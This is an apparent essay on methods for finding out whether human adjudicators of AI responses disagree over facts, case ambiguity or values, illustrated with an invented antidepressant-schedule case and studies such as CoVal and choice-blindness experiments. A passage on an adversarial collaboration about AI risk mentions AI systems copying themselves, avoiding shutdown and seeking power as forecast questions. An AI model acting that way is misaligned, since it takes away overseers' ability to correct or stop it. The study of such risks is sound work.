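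Five of the seven who didn't disapprove also expected bad consequences of some kind, though they may have thought these would be minor or that the risk was the pair's own business. If the researchers had asked only those who disapproved, both beliefs would have looked like good explanations. The belief about the relationship distinguishes the two groups much better. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, compared with about once in 18 times for the difference in the second row.

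Researchers studying a panel should ask the majority and the dissenters the same questions, and those questions should name specific consequences. In the antidepressant case, yes voters and no voters might all agree that "something could go wrong" but disagree sharply about how many men will abruptly stop taking their pills.

Royzman and colleagues asked their questions at different times to reduce post hoc justification. In their third study, 53 students gave a verdict on Julie and Mark, and four weeks later answered questions about whether the act was harmless and whether breaking a moral norm for fun can be wrong if nobody gets hurt. Someone who has just condemned an act has a motive to call it harmful, and that motive should weaken over four weeks. After accounting for the students' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the researchers estimated the rate of genuine dumbfounding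 at about zero.

That is good evidence that people who disapproved usually had a reason available, but weaker evidence that the reason produced the verdict. A student who had long believed that incest damages families could still have disapproved out of disgust. The samples were also small and consisted of undergraduates on psychology courses, so the exact proportions may not hold for other groups.

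### Asking whether a fact would change the verdict

A what-if question tries to find out directly whether the verdict depends on the belief. For the antidepressant case, the researchers could ask everyone:

- Suppose a good study found that 90 of every 100 men in his position who got a refusal stopped their pills abruptly. Should the assistant give him the schedule?
- Suppose it found instead that 90 of every 100 went back to their doctor and stayed on the pills until the appointment. Should the assistant give him the schedule?

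In the simple model that treats a verdict as a sum, Bill would change his vote after the first question. He expects 25 men in 100 to stop abruptly even with a schedule, so the schedule would now prevent 65 abrupt stops. If his other expectations and his weights stay the same, his total becomes 0.65 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = +0.5, just enough for a yes. Ada would probably change her vote after the second question, because a refusal would then do what she had hoped the schedule would do. Someone who thinks an assistant must never give out dosing schedules would answer no both times.

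Survey answers about capital punishment can be interpreted in very different ways. For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California; 58.8 per cent supported the death penalty and 30.8 per cent opposed it. Respondents indicated that their attitude wouldn't change if they turned out to be wrong about whether executions deter murder, and they tended to agree with every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that people's attitudes didn't stem from reasoned beliefs and might instead be an emotional reflection of how they saw themselves politically.

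In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, Radelet and Akers (1996) used polls by the American company Gallup to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that belief in deterrence was a major factor in public support for the death penalty. In 1986, 70 per cent of respondents supported it, but only 51 per cent said they would still do so if new evidence proved that it didn't deter murder. In 1991, the figures were 76 and 52 per cent.

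The two sets of results are closer than the conclusions suggest. In the Gallup polls, roughly a quarter to a third of supporters would have changed their minds, so most would still have supported the death penalty even if it deterred no one. Differences in the questions, the years and the people surveyed could explain some of the remaining gap. But a developer would draw different lessons from the two sets of results, because better evidence would have changed few minds among Ellsworth and Ross's respondents, while it could have changed the minds of about a third of the death penalty's supporters in 1991.

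Radelet and Akers also cite Ellsworth and Ross's survey, in which 82 per cent of supporters agreed that "we need capital punishment" to show criminals that society means business, compared with 3.1 per cent of opponents. Radelet and Akers treat this as evidence that belief in deterrence is a foundation of support. But the same respondents also said that changing their beliefs about deterrence wouldn't change their attitude. Two sides can therefore differ by almost 80 points on a belief even if that belief isn't why they disagree.

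The wording probably made the gap larger. An opponent might think executions frighten some criminals but still deny that "we need" them, so agreeing with the statement reflects approval as well as belief. Asking how many murders a year the death penalty prevents would have come closer to measuring belief alone. Similarly, a researcher shouldn't ask adjudicators whether they agree that "men like him need a schedule to stay safe".

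It also matters which side is asked, and about which evidence. In 1991, Gallup put its question about evidence against deterrence only to people who favoured the death penalty. If everyone else counts as an opponent, the changes of mind they reported would have turned a split of 76 to 24 into one of 52 to 48. The number of disagreeing pairs in every 100 people would have risen from 1,824 to 2,496. So belief in deterrence may have mattered to many people's verdicts, but agreeing that there was no deterrent effect would have left the public more divided. Evidence that executions do prevent murders might have won over some opponents and reduced the division, but the question didn't cover that possibility. With a panel, it is worth asking both sides about both kinds of evidence.

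Support for the death penalty also depended on what people thought would happen to a murderer who wasn't executed. Many respondents wrongly believed that he would soon be free. In 1991, support would have dropped from 76 to 53 per cent if life imprisonment without parole had been available, which is about as large a drop as the one for deterrence. For the antidepressant case, the researchers need to say what the assistant would do if it didn't give a schedule. An adjudicator might prefer the schedule to a bare refusal but not to a refusal that explains the danger of stopping suddenly.

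People answering a what-if question have to predict their own behaviour, and they may get it wrong. An adjudicator may say that no evidence would move her because changing her mind sounds unprincipled. Another may promise to follow the evidence because that sounds reasonable, then find fault with any study that goes against her. An adjudicator might also reject the supposed finding without saying so, as people did with the trolley, so it helps to ask her afterwards how believable she found it.

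### Giving half the panel the same evidence

Researchers can show people real evidence instead of relying on people's predictions about themselves. Everyone first votes on the case and estimates the consequences. A random half then reads a one-page summary of what patients did after a refusal, while the other half reads an irrelevant text of similar length, such as a history of antidepressants. Everyone then estimates the consequences and votes again. Researchers need the second group because some votes change for no particular reason.

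Suppose 200 adjudicators vote 120 to 80 in favour of giving the schedule. Each half of the group starts with 60 yes voters and 40 no voters. The summary shows that most men stop abruptly after a refusal. The table gives an invented result.

| | Read the evidence | Read the other text |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from no to yes | 24 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Changed from yes to no | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Final vote | 81 to 19 | 61 to 39 |
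| Disagreeing pairs | 1,539 | 2,379 |

The evidence reduced the number of disagreeing pairs by about 35 per cent compared with the other text. The 20-point difference in the yes vote is about 3.2 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from different factual beliefs.

The researchers should check the estimates before they interpret the votes. If the people who read the evidence still expect what they expected before, the experiment hasn't tested whether their beliefs matter. This may happen often, because people are reluctant to give up a belief. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross in which participants read cases suggesting that risk-taking made people better or worse firefighters. The experimenters then told them that this evidence was completely discredited, but that had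 only a minimal effect on their later judgments.

If the adjudicators' estimates converge but they still vote differently, their beliefs about those consequences probably didn't divide them. An exception is when the evidence supports an estimate in the middle, where Ada and Bill would still vote differently. Both sides may also now agree about abrupt stops but still disagree about relapses, which the summary didn't mention.

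The votes might also change even if the estimates don't, perhaps because some adjudicators took the summary as a hint that the researchers wanted a yes. To check this, a third group could read equally good evidence that points the other way, if any exists. If that group's votes also move towards yes, the panel is probably responding to something other than the findings.

Evidence may change what adjudicators value as well as what they expect. A summary of abrupt stops will probably mention how unpleasant withdrawal is, which could make adjudicators care more about preventing it. Careful researchers would therefore describe how often men stop and leave out what happens to them afterwards, or give both groups the same description of withdrawal.

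The main drawback is that the evidence has to exist. Researchers could invent a study, but adjudicators who later learned of the deception might not trust the next summary. When nobody knows what men do after a refusal, researchers can only ask adjudicators what-if questions or collect the evidence themselves.

### How much can one question settle?

Before paying for a study, a developer might want to know how much of the disagreement it would probably remove. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, worked on this problem in a dispute about the danger of AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project. An adversarial collaboration is a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

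The 22 participants disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Eleven, all experts in relevant subjects, were concerned. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had referred them. The other eleven were sceptics. Nine were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and two were experts. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, making forecasts and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

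The participants estimated a probability. They did not have to vote on what an AI system should do, so different values could explain their disagreement only if those values had influenced their estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk as much as possible and would usually be known by 2030. Its public repository of the project's code and data, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's forecasts conditional on the answers. The researchers scored the questions on two measures. "Value of information" is how much a person expects an answer to change her own belief. "Value of discrimination" is how much the answer is expected to reduce the gap between two people's beliefs.

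This example illustrates the second score with invented numbers and a simplified method. The question is whether evaluators will find by 2030 that AI systems have certain dangerous capabilities.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 30% | 27% | 17% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

Each person's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would give after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the concerned participant, that is 0.3 × 27 + 0.7 × 17 = 20. The gap between the two people is now about 19.9 percentage points. It would be 26 points after a yes and about 17 after a no. If we use the average of their two probabilities for a yes, 20 per cent, the expected gap is 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 17 = 18.8 points. We therefore expect the answer to narrow the gap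 by about 1.1 points, or between 5 and 6 per cent.

If the answer were yes, the two people would be further apart in percentage points, even though the sceptic's estimate would become about eight times as high. The expected gap shrinks only because they disagree about how likely a yes is. If they gave it the same probability, the expected gap would be the same as the current one, however much the answer moved them both, provided that the concerned participant remained the more worried of the two whatever the answer. A good crux is therefore a question that matters to both sides and on which they expect different answers.

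The real effects were about as small as in the example. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the median pair's 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5 per cent. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but said real demonstrations would change their estimates. The concerned participants would worry less if AI improved for years without showing such abilities.

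Other questions tended to matter to only one side. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research on AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Some widely debated topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, didn't seem to be strong cruxes for either side.

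Five per cent may be a better result than it sounds. The Institute knew of no earlier project that had used these scores on questions about AI, so it had nothing to compare the result with. It also notes that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single question that settles much, because if there were one, they would already disagree less. But twenty questions worth 5 per cent each could still leave much of the disagreement in place. The scores can't simply be added up, because the answers to different questions are linked. For example, an AI system that seeks power is more likely if AI can also copy itself. The researchers didn't know how strong these links were.

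### Agreeing on more facts than it seemed

The eight weeks of argument didn't bring the groups much closer. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Everybody took part in the discussions, so there was no comparison group. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

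Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Their other expectations were also closer than their headline estimates. Asked how likely AI was to outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, the sceptics gave a median of 90 per cent and the concerned group 88 per cent. When the Institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in human well-being, the medians were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group.

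Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

Some of these differences came from more general assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These are still disagreements about how the world works and how to learn about it, but no study due by 2030 is likely to settle them. A panel's disagreement could likewise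 be factual, in that its members would vote the same way if they shared the same expectations, even though no available evidence could bring those expectations together.

The Institute's participants may not be typical. The groups differed in profession and social circle as well as opinion, and one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds. They may have trusted their peers to weigh the evidence well, or it may be that people tend to believe what those around them believe. Either way, researchers should collect adjudicators' estimates privately, before anyone sees how the others answered.

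A developer could use similar scores, based on votes instead of risk estimates, to choose which facts to investigate for a hard case. Suppose the ten people on the antidepressant panel answer the two what-if questions about refusals. They vote nine to one for the schedule if most men stopped abruptly, and eight to two against it if most went back to their doctors. The original six-to-four vote has 24 pairs of people who disagree, while these votes have 9 and 16. If the two findings seem equally likely, a study would leave 12.5 such pairs on average, about 48 per cent fewer than the original vote.

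This is far more than 5 per cent, partly because a small change in belief can change a vote from no to yes. It also assumes that the adjudicators know how they would vote. If they resemble the Californians who said that evidence on deterrence wouldn't affect them, the what-if answers will show that the study isn't worth doing. If they wrongly think they would follow the evidence, the developer will find that out only after paying for the study.

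## Do the reasons people give reveal the source?

The most obvious way to find out why adjudicators disagree is to ask them. Models fitted to each person's past verdicts don't require asking, but they show only what a verdict depends on, not why. A stated reason, or *rationale*, could explain why if it reflects how the person really decided.

Researchers collect rationales in several ways. A text box under the vote lets people give reasons nobody expected, but many will leave it empty. Adjudicators can also tick the criteria that mattered to them on a list, or rate how much each one mattered. A list is quicker to fill in and count, but it can suggest reasons people didn't have. In studies of offensive language, people sometimes highlight the words that led to their label. An interviewer can ask what somebody meant, but interviews are slow, and the questions can change the answers, as when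 students dropped their reasons for condemning Julie and Mark.

### Sorting reasons by source

A *coder* reads the rationales and assigns each one to a source. Suppose four people on the antidepressant panel explain their votes like this:

| Vote | Rationale | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| No | "I took it that nobody was supervising him." | Case ambiguity |
| Yes | "If it turns him away, he'll stop taking them tonight." | Factual belief |
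| Yes | "It's his treatment, so it's his decision." | Values |
| No | "It is dangerous." | Any of the three |

The coder looks for an assumption about the man, a prediction, or a claim about what matters regardless of the outcome. "It is dangerous" could be any of these. The adjudicator who wrote it may have pictured a man with severe depression and no doctor. She may expect many such men to relapse, or she may accept that few will and think an assistant shouldn't take even that risk. A coder who has to pick one label is guessing, so it is better to mark the answer as unclear and ask her what she thinks would happen, and to how many men.

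Even the clearer rationales are incomplete. "He'll stop taking them tonight" is a reason to answer only for someone who thinks stopping tonight would be bad. "It's his decision" may depend on a belief that he understands the risks. Coders also need reasons from both sides, since a belief that yes and no voters share can't explain their disagreement.

Two coders should work separately, so that researchers can check how far the labels depend on who assigned them. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

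$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of rationales on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 rationales, and each assigns half to factual beliefs and a quarter to each of the other two sources. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5 per cent, so kappa is 0.425 ÷ 0.625 = 0.68.

### Rated criteria in CoVal

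In January 2026, OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset of criteria that about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries had written and rated for disputed requests (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The requests came from the collective alignment survey, which had also led OpenAI to change its Model Spec.

Each participant saw up to 20 invented requests. For each one, they ranked four chatbot responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant a response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

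Language models then removed criteria that seemed unusable, leaving 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per request. The researchers released these as CoVal-full. For a smaller version, CoVal-core, they merged redundant criteria and kept up to four per request that had high ratings and didn't conflict with each other.

To score a response against CoVal-full, the researchers add up a contribution from every criterion it satisfies:

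$$S = \sum_k \bar r_k \, n_k^{1/4}$$

Here r̄ is the average rating of criterion k, and n is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated +4 on average contributes 4 × 2 = 8, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated +8. S is then divided by the highest total a response could achieve.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three responses to each request they saw, from a set of 140 requests. Some of them had taken part before and others were new. Given two responses, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People disagree with each other, so no single score could come close to 100 per cent. When the researchers averaged everybody's rankings into one order, the scores matched it on about three quarters of the pairs.

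So the criteria do help predict what people will like, but it is less clear that they were people's reasons. Participants ranked the responses first, and may then have approved of whatever their favourite did. Someone who liked a response for its confident tone might also have rated its statistics highly. If confident responses tend to contain statistics, that rating would also predict her later choices.

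### What a rating mixes together

One CoVal request is about whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Some criteria are about evidence, such as citing data from real trials, and others are about neutrality, such as giving arguments on both sides. But a criterion for taking a clear, one-sided stance also has a positive average rating.

That could mean that people want different things from an assistant. But under another criterion, the response should stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming either way. Two people could both accept this criterion and still disagree, because one thinks the evidence is overwhelming and the other thinks it is mixed. Their disagreement would be factual, even though one seems to value balance and the other a clear answer.

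Another criterion is that the response should take seriously the possibility that a basic income reduces the incentive to work. People's ratings of this criterion presumably depend partly on how likely they think that is. Such a rating combines a belief with a value, as an answer to "How risky is it?" does, although Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a way to find the values behind people's preferences.

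For this request, CoVal-core keeps criteria about evidence, balance and work incentives, and one against implying that poorer people are lazy. It omits the criterion that calls for a one-sided stance and the one that makes neutrality depend on the evidence. Omitting them makes sense for scoring, which requires criteria that one response can satisfy together. But those two criteria were among the most informative about why people disagreed.

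Averaging has a similar effect. If half the participants rated a criterion +10 and the other half −10, it would contribute nothing to the score, even though participants disagreed about it as much as possible. Anyone using data like these to study disagreement should look at the spread of the ratings before the average.

The cleaning may also have removed useful reasons. The language models discarded criteria that were ambiguous, contradictory or "excessively subjective". One example asked the response to be neutral and also to take a side. Its writer may have been careless or torn, or may have wanted a neutral tone with a firm conclusion about the economics. If a request is unclear, some people's reasons will be unclear because of it, and removing those reasons will make the request look clearer than it was. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the models' quirks can affect what counts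 as ambiguous. They released CoVal-full so that others could check the shorter version, but CoVal-full contains only the criteria that survived the cleaning.

### Paint or blood

Open comments can show that people who tick the same reason mean different things by it. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) showed 637 people AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them. For each image, people rated how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it, ticked reasons such as violent or sexual content, and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, on 16.8 per cent of the images they rated.

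One prompt asked for an image of red paint over a sleeping man. People ticked "violent" 28 times for the image and "not harmful" four times. Some comments described a man covered in blood, while others said it was supposed to be paint but that people wouldn't know that without an explanation. So "violent" may have been ticked both by people who saw blood and by people who saw paint but expected others to see blood. Telling the annotators it was paint might change the first group's minds, but it would give the second group no new information.

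Other comments revealed problems with the task. Some people judged the prompt too, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. Some saw a distorted face as a technical fault, while others saw it as a sign of pain or harm. People also added context of their own, for example by assuming a story behind an animal on a road or deciding that an unidentified flag was American. A coder could use these comments to trace disagreements to unclear instructions or missing facts, which would have been hard to do from the ratings and ticked reasons alone.

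However, a third of the participants left no comments, while 90 people left more than 20 each. People were also more likely to comment on images they considered violent, sexual or stereotyped than on ones they considered harmless. If people who voted no on the antidepressant panel explained themselves more often than those who voted yes, a coder would understand the no side better. Requiring everyone to comment would help, though it might also produce more reasons like "It is dangerous".

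### When researchers supply the reasons

A developer with thousands of old votes but no rationales may try to work out the reasons from what people were voting on. Zhang and colleagues did this for two collections of disputed AI responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They read 100 disputed pairs from each and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then independently labelled another 50 pairs from each collection.

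| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

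The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because a pair can have several causes. The three coders' kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, where a match meant choosing exactly the same set of causes. That is reasonable agreement for a long list, but it shows only that the coders made similar guesses, since nobody asked the annotators.

Guessing this way probably favours causes that are easy to see. In one pair of responses about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one has 356 words and the other 53. Length is the obvious explanation for a preference, but an annotator might have preferred the short response because it left the decision to the giver. Beliefs about consequences are even harder to see in the text, which may be another reason the list has no heading for them.

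*HateXplain* is a dataset of social media posts whose annotators highlighted the words they based their labels on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. For each pair of annotators who disagreed, it divides the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was above 0.5 for 58.2 per cent of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

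The study concludes that these annotators had different thresholds for calling something hateful, rather than misreading the posts. The overlap in their highlights is good evidence that they were looking at the same words. But two people can highlight the same slur and make different assumptions about who wrote it, or expect it to do different amounts of harm. A shared highlight, like the reason "It is dangerous", therefore doesn't show whether people differ in their factual beliefs or their values.

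Whether people agree more about labels or about the words they highlight as reasons varies by dataset. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives agreement scores of 0.42 for the labels in HateXplain and 0.49 for the highlighted words. In a Brazilian dataset, the scores were 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words.

People also differ in the kinds of reasons they usually give. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts the free-text reasons annotators gave when judging how one sentence related to another. Some annotators relied mostly on the meanings of the words, while one drew unusually often on background knowledge. When two adjudicators give different kinds of reasons, the difference may therefore reflect only how they usually explain themselves.

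Sorting disagreements by hand is slow and difficult. *ToxiREX* (2026), a paper on a dataset about toxic comments, did this for only a small part of its data. Some of those disagreements were just consequences of earlier ones. In the antidepressant case, two people might disagree about whether the schedule is risky only because they had made different assumptions about a doctor. A coder who counted both disagreements would wrongly conclude that the split came from different factual beliefs as well as from the missing fact.

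### People can explain choices they didn't make

All these methods assume that people know why they reached their verdicts. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises their best-known experiment. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist.

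Moral verdicts can be hard to explain too. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave trolley problems to website visitors. When it was the first case they saw, 89 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert the train, but only 11 per cent thought it permissible to push the man. The researchers then asked people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why.

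The researchers accepted any factual difference between the cases as a sufficient explanation, however irrelevant it might seem. Even so, 70 per cent of the explanations they analysed were insufficient. Some people mentioned a gut feeling. Others defended one verdict by the number of lives saved and the other by saying that killing is wrong, without explaining why they had switched principles. People who had read moral philosophy did better, but only 41 per cent of them gave a sufficient explanation.

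The 70 per cent figure leaves out many people. Of 597 participants, Hauser and colleagues excluded 267 because their answers were blank or added assumptions to the case. The insufficient explanations came from about 231 people, or 39 per cent of all participants. Some of the excluded people assumed that a man's body couldn't stop a train, or that the five people would hear it coming. Such answers are among the most useful for diagnosing a split because they suggest that people doubted the stated outcome. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people invented these assumptions because they couldn't explain their verdicts. Their data can't rule that out, but the experiments in which people's own estimates of the outcome predicted their choices suggest that at least some of the doubts were real.

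Choice blindness experiments provide more direct evidence that people can make up reasons. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some were general principles, and others were about current disputes, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three of their answers, after using a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of the three statements while leaving the ratings unchanged.

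Participants failed to notice slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People with stronger opinions about a statement noticed more often, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals on statements they had rated at the end of the scale.

Wu found the same thing in a task closer to adjudication. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and sometimes had to justify their choice. In 200 of these justifications, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to object in 91 per cent of them. One participant, asked to explain a choice between two answers about the name "morning star", praised a detail that appeared only in the answer she had rejected. Other justifications still fitted the original choice.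 Some people may also have noticed the swap without saying so, since 40 per cent showed some awareness of it. The 91 per cent therefore probably overstates how often people were fooled.

These experiments show that a fluent, sensible rationale isn't good evidence of what produced the verdict, but not that people's reasons are usually false. A person defending an answer she never gave has to invent a reason, whereas an adjudicator explaining her real vote may remember what she was thinking. The risk of an invented rationale is greatest for an adjudicator who hardly preferred yes to no, because she could probably have argued for either.

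### Testing a reason

A researcher can treat an adjudicator's stated reason as a hypothesis about what led to the verdict. They can test it by changing the feature the adjudicator cited and checking whether the vote changes.

Suppose 100 people vote yes on the schedule, and 40 of them say that the man would otherwise stop his pills that night. The researchers then add a line in which he says he'll keep taking them until he finds a schedule he trusts. If fear of an abrupt stop produced the votes of the 40 who mentioned it, they should now be more likely than the other 60 to vote no. An invented set of results shows three possibilities.

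| Changed to no, of the 40 who gave the reason | Changed to no, of the 60 who didn't | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (60%) | 9 (15%) | The reason mattered, and people could tell whether it mattered to them |
| 13 (33%) | 20 (33%) | The feature mattered, but people couldn't tell whether it mattered to them |
| 2 (5%) | 3 (5%) | The reason probably came after the verdict |

The people who gave the reason may also differ from the rest in other ways. And someone who has just written that she is worried about an abrupt stop may feel obliged to change her vote when that worry disappears. To check for this, the researchers can ask a random half of the panel for reasons and give everyone the new version. If those asked change their votes much more often than the others, asking for reasons has affected the result.

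The follow-up study for CoVal contains something close to such a test. For each request, a language model rewrote a popular response to satisfy more of the criteria, and wrote another version meant only to be clearer and more helpful. A preference for the version that met more criteria would be some evidence that the criteria mattered to people, although rewriting a whole response also changes many other things.

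Researchers should also test features that nobody mentions, because stated reasons can leave out a distinction that affected the verdicts. Hauser and colleagues wrote two cases in which someone throws a switch that kills one person and saves five. In the first, the collision with that person is the means of saving the five, while in the second it is only a side effect. Separate groups judged the cases, and 56 per cent found the act permissible when the collision was the means, compared with 72 per cent when it was a side effect. Of the 23 people who later judged the two cases differently and gave an explanation that the coders could assess, only three gave a sufficient one.

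A reason can be useful even if it had nothing to do with the vote. If a pharmacist on the panel voted no by instinct and then pointed out that quickly reducing the dose of a particular drug is dangerous, her warning would be worth checking, but it would be poor evidence of why she disagreed with the others.

### Language models as coders

A large panel may write more rationales than people have time to read, so researchers sometimes have language models code them. How well this works depends on what the model has to find.

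Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect six kinds of moral concern in the comments about images, including care for others, and purity, which involves disgust and contamination. They first tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained people had labelled. It did best on care, finding 42 per cent of the care posts, and 75 per cent of its care labels were correct. It found only 20 per cent of the 456 purity posts, and 31 per cent of its purity labels were correct.

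The researchers then reported that people agreed less about images when the comments expressed care or purity. The purity result depends on a coder that missed four out of five examples in the test, so human coders need to confirm it. The test also used Reddit posts, and comments on images may be easier or harder to code.

Wu had more success with narrower questions. Two language models agreed perfectly on whether each of the 200 justifications mentioned that the response had been swapped. In a separate part of the study, two other models judged whether chatbots had noticed a false report of their own earlier choice. They agreed 95.8 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.77 because most answers fell into one category, which made the agreement expected by chance about 82 per cent. Deciding which response a person's justification described was harder. After four models had classified the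 justifications and a person had checked them all, a second group of models still changed 13 labels.

Agreement between models can't show that they are right, since they may share the same mistake. Before relying on a model, a developer should have two people code a few hundred of the panel's rationales and compare the model's labels with theirs separately for each source, because a model that correctly recognises predictions about the man may still miss assumptions about his doctor. The model should also be able to answer "unclear". Otherwise it will assign a source to an ambiguous rationale such as "It is dangerous", and nobody will ask the adjudicator what she meant.

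## When is what remains a difference in values?

Suppose a developer has added the missing facts to the antidepressant case, defined the terms in the rule and shown everybody the same evidence about what men do after a refusal, and some adjudicators still vote no. They may disagree on a question nobody asked them, so their votes don't prove that they have different values, even if no other source of disagreement seems to be left.

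In the invented experiment with 200 adjudicators, 19 of the 100 people who read the evidence still voted no. If the researchers asked these 19 what worried them, perhaps six would expect men to share their schedules with people on other drugs. Another five might suspect the man wanted the schedule for somebody else, such as a wife whose pills he controls. The evidence about abrupt stops doesn't address either worry, so 11 of the 19 may have a factual belief or a reading of the case that the researchers missed.

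Researchers can never be sure they have asked about every unclear detail or factual belief that could explain a disagreement. A developer who wants to attribute the disagreement to values therefore needs positive evidence that people's priorities differ.

### Trade-offs with the facts fixed

Researchers can ask directly how adjudicators trade one consequence off against another, with the consequences given as numbers. For the antidepressant case, they could ask:

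- Suppose 1,000 men like him ask for a schedule. If the assistant answers them all, 200 more of them will go without seeing a doctor. How many abrupt stops would answering have to prevent for it to be the right policy?

Ada gives an abrupt stop and a skipped visit the same weight, so she should say 200. Bill gives a skipped visit one and a half times the weight of an abrupt stop, so he should say 300. Dividing each person's answer by 200 gives the weight they put on a skipped visit relative to an abrupt stop.

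| Adjudicator | Abrupt stops that answering must prevent | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 200 | 1 |
| Bill | 300 | 1.5 |
| Thinks an assistant must never give out schedules | No number is enough | None |
| Thinks an adult is always owed an answer | 0 | 0 |

When a case states the outcome for one person, people often don't believe it. They may find a figure for 1,000 men easier to accept, because a study could plausibly produce one.

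An exchange rate can also depend on a factual belief. A skipped visit is bad mostly because of what may follow. Suppose Ada and Bill both give a relapse a weight of 100, but she thinks 10 in every 100 men who skip a doctor's visit will relapse as a result, while he thinks 15 will. A skipped visit then has a weight of 0.10 × 100 = 10 for her and 0.15 × 100 = 15 for him. These are the same weights that looked like a difference in values before, but on this account Ada and Bill disagree only about facts.

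The researchers should therefore keep asking why an outcome matters, then put the question in terms of the outcomes people mention last. Here those might be relapses, weeks of withdrawal symptoms, and men who didn't get to decide for themselves. This process has no definite stopping point, since a relapse is also bad partly because of what follows it. But if Ada and Bill still give different exchange rates between relapses and weeks of withdrawal, they are much more likely to have different values.

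"No number is enough" is easier to interpret, because no belief about how often men stop abruptly could change it. Some people may say this only because they dislike putting numbers on suffering, so researchers should ask them what they would do if answering prevented all 1,000 men from stopping abruptly.

### The same priorities in other cases

If Bill cares more than Ada about protecting people from their own decisions, his judgments should reflect that in unrelated cases too. The researchers could describe a woman who wants a plan for a five-day fast, a climber who wants a winter route up a mountain, and a man who wants help moving his savings into his brother's business. Each case would state how many people an answer would help and how many it would hurt. If Bill demands more benefit than Ada before allowing an answer in every case, he probably gives protection more weight in general.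 If he is stricter only about antidepressants, he more likely believes something about them that the researchers haven't found.

Stating the numbers is essential because a general belief produces the same pattern across cases as a general priority. Without them, Bill might be stricter in every case because he thinks people are generally reckless, or that they usually do what a chatbot tells them.

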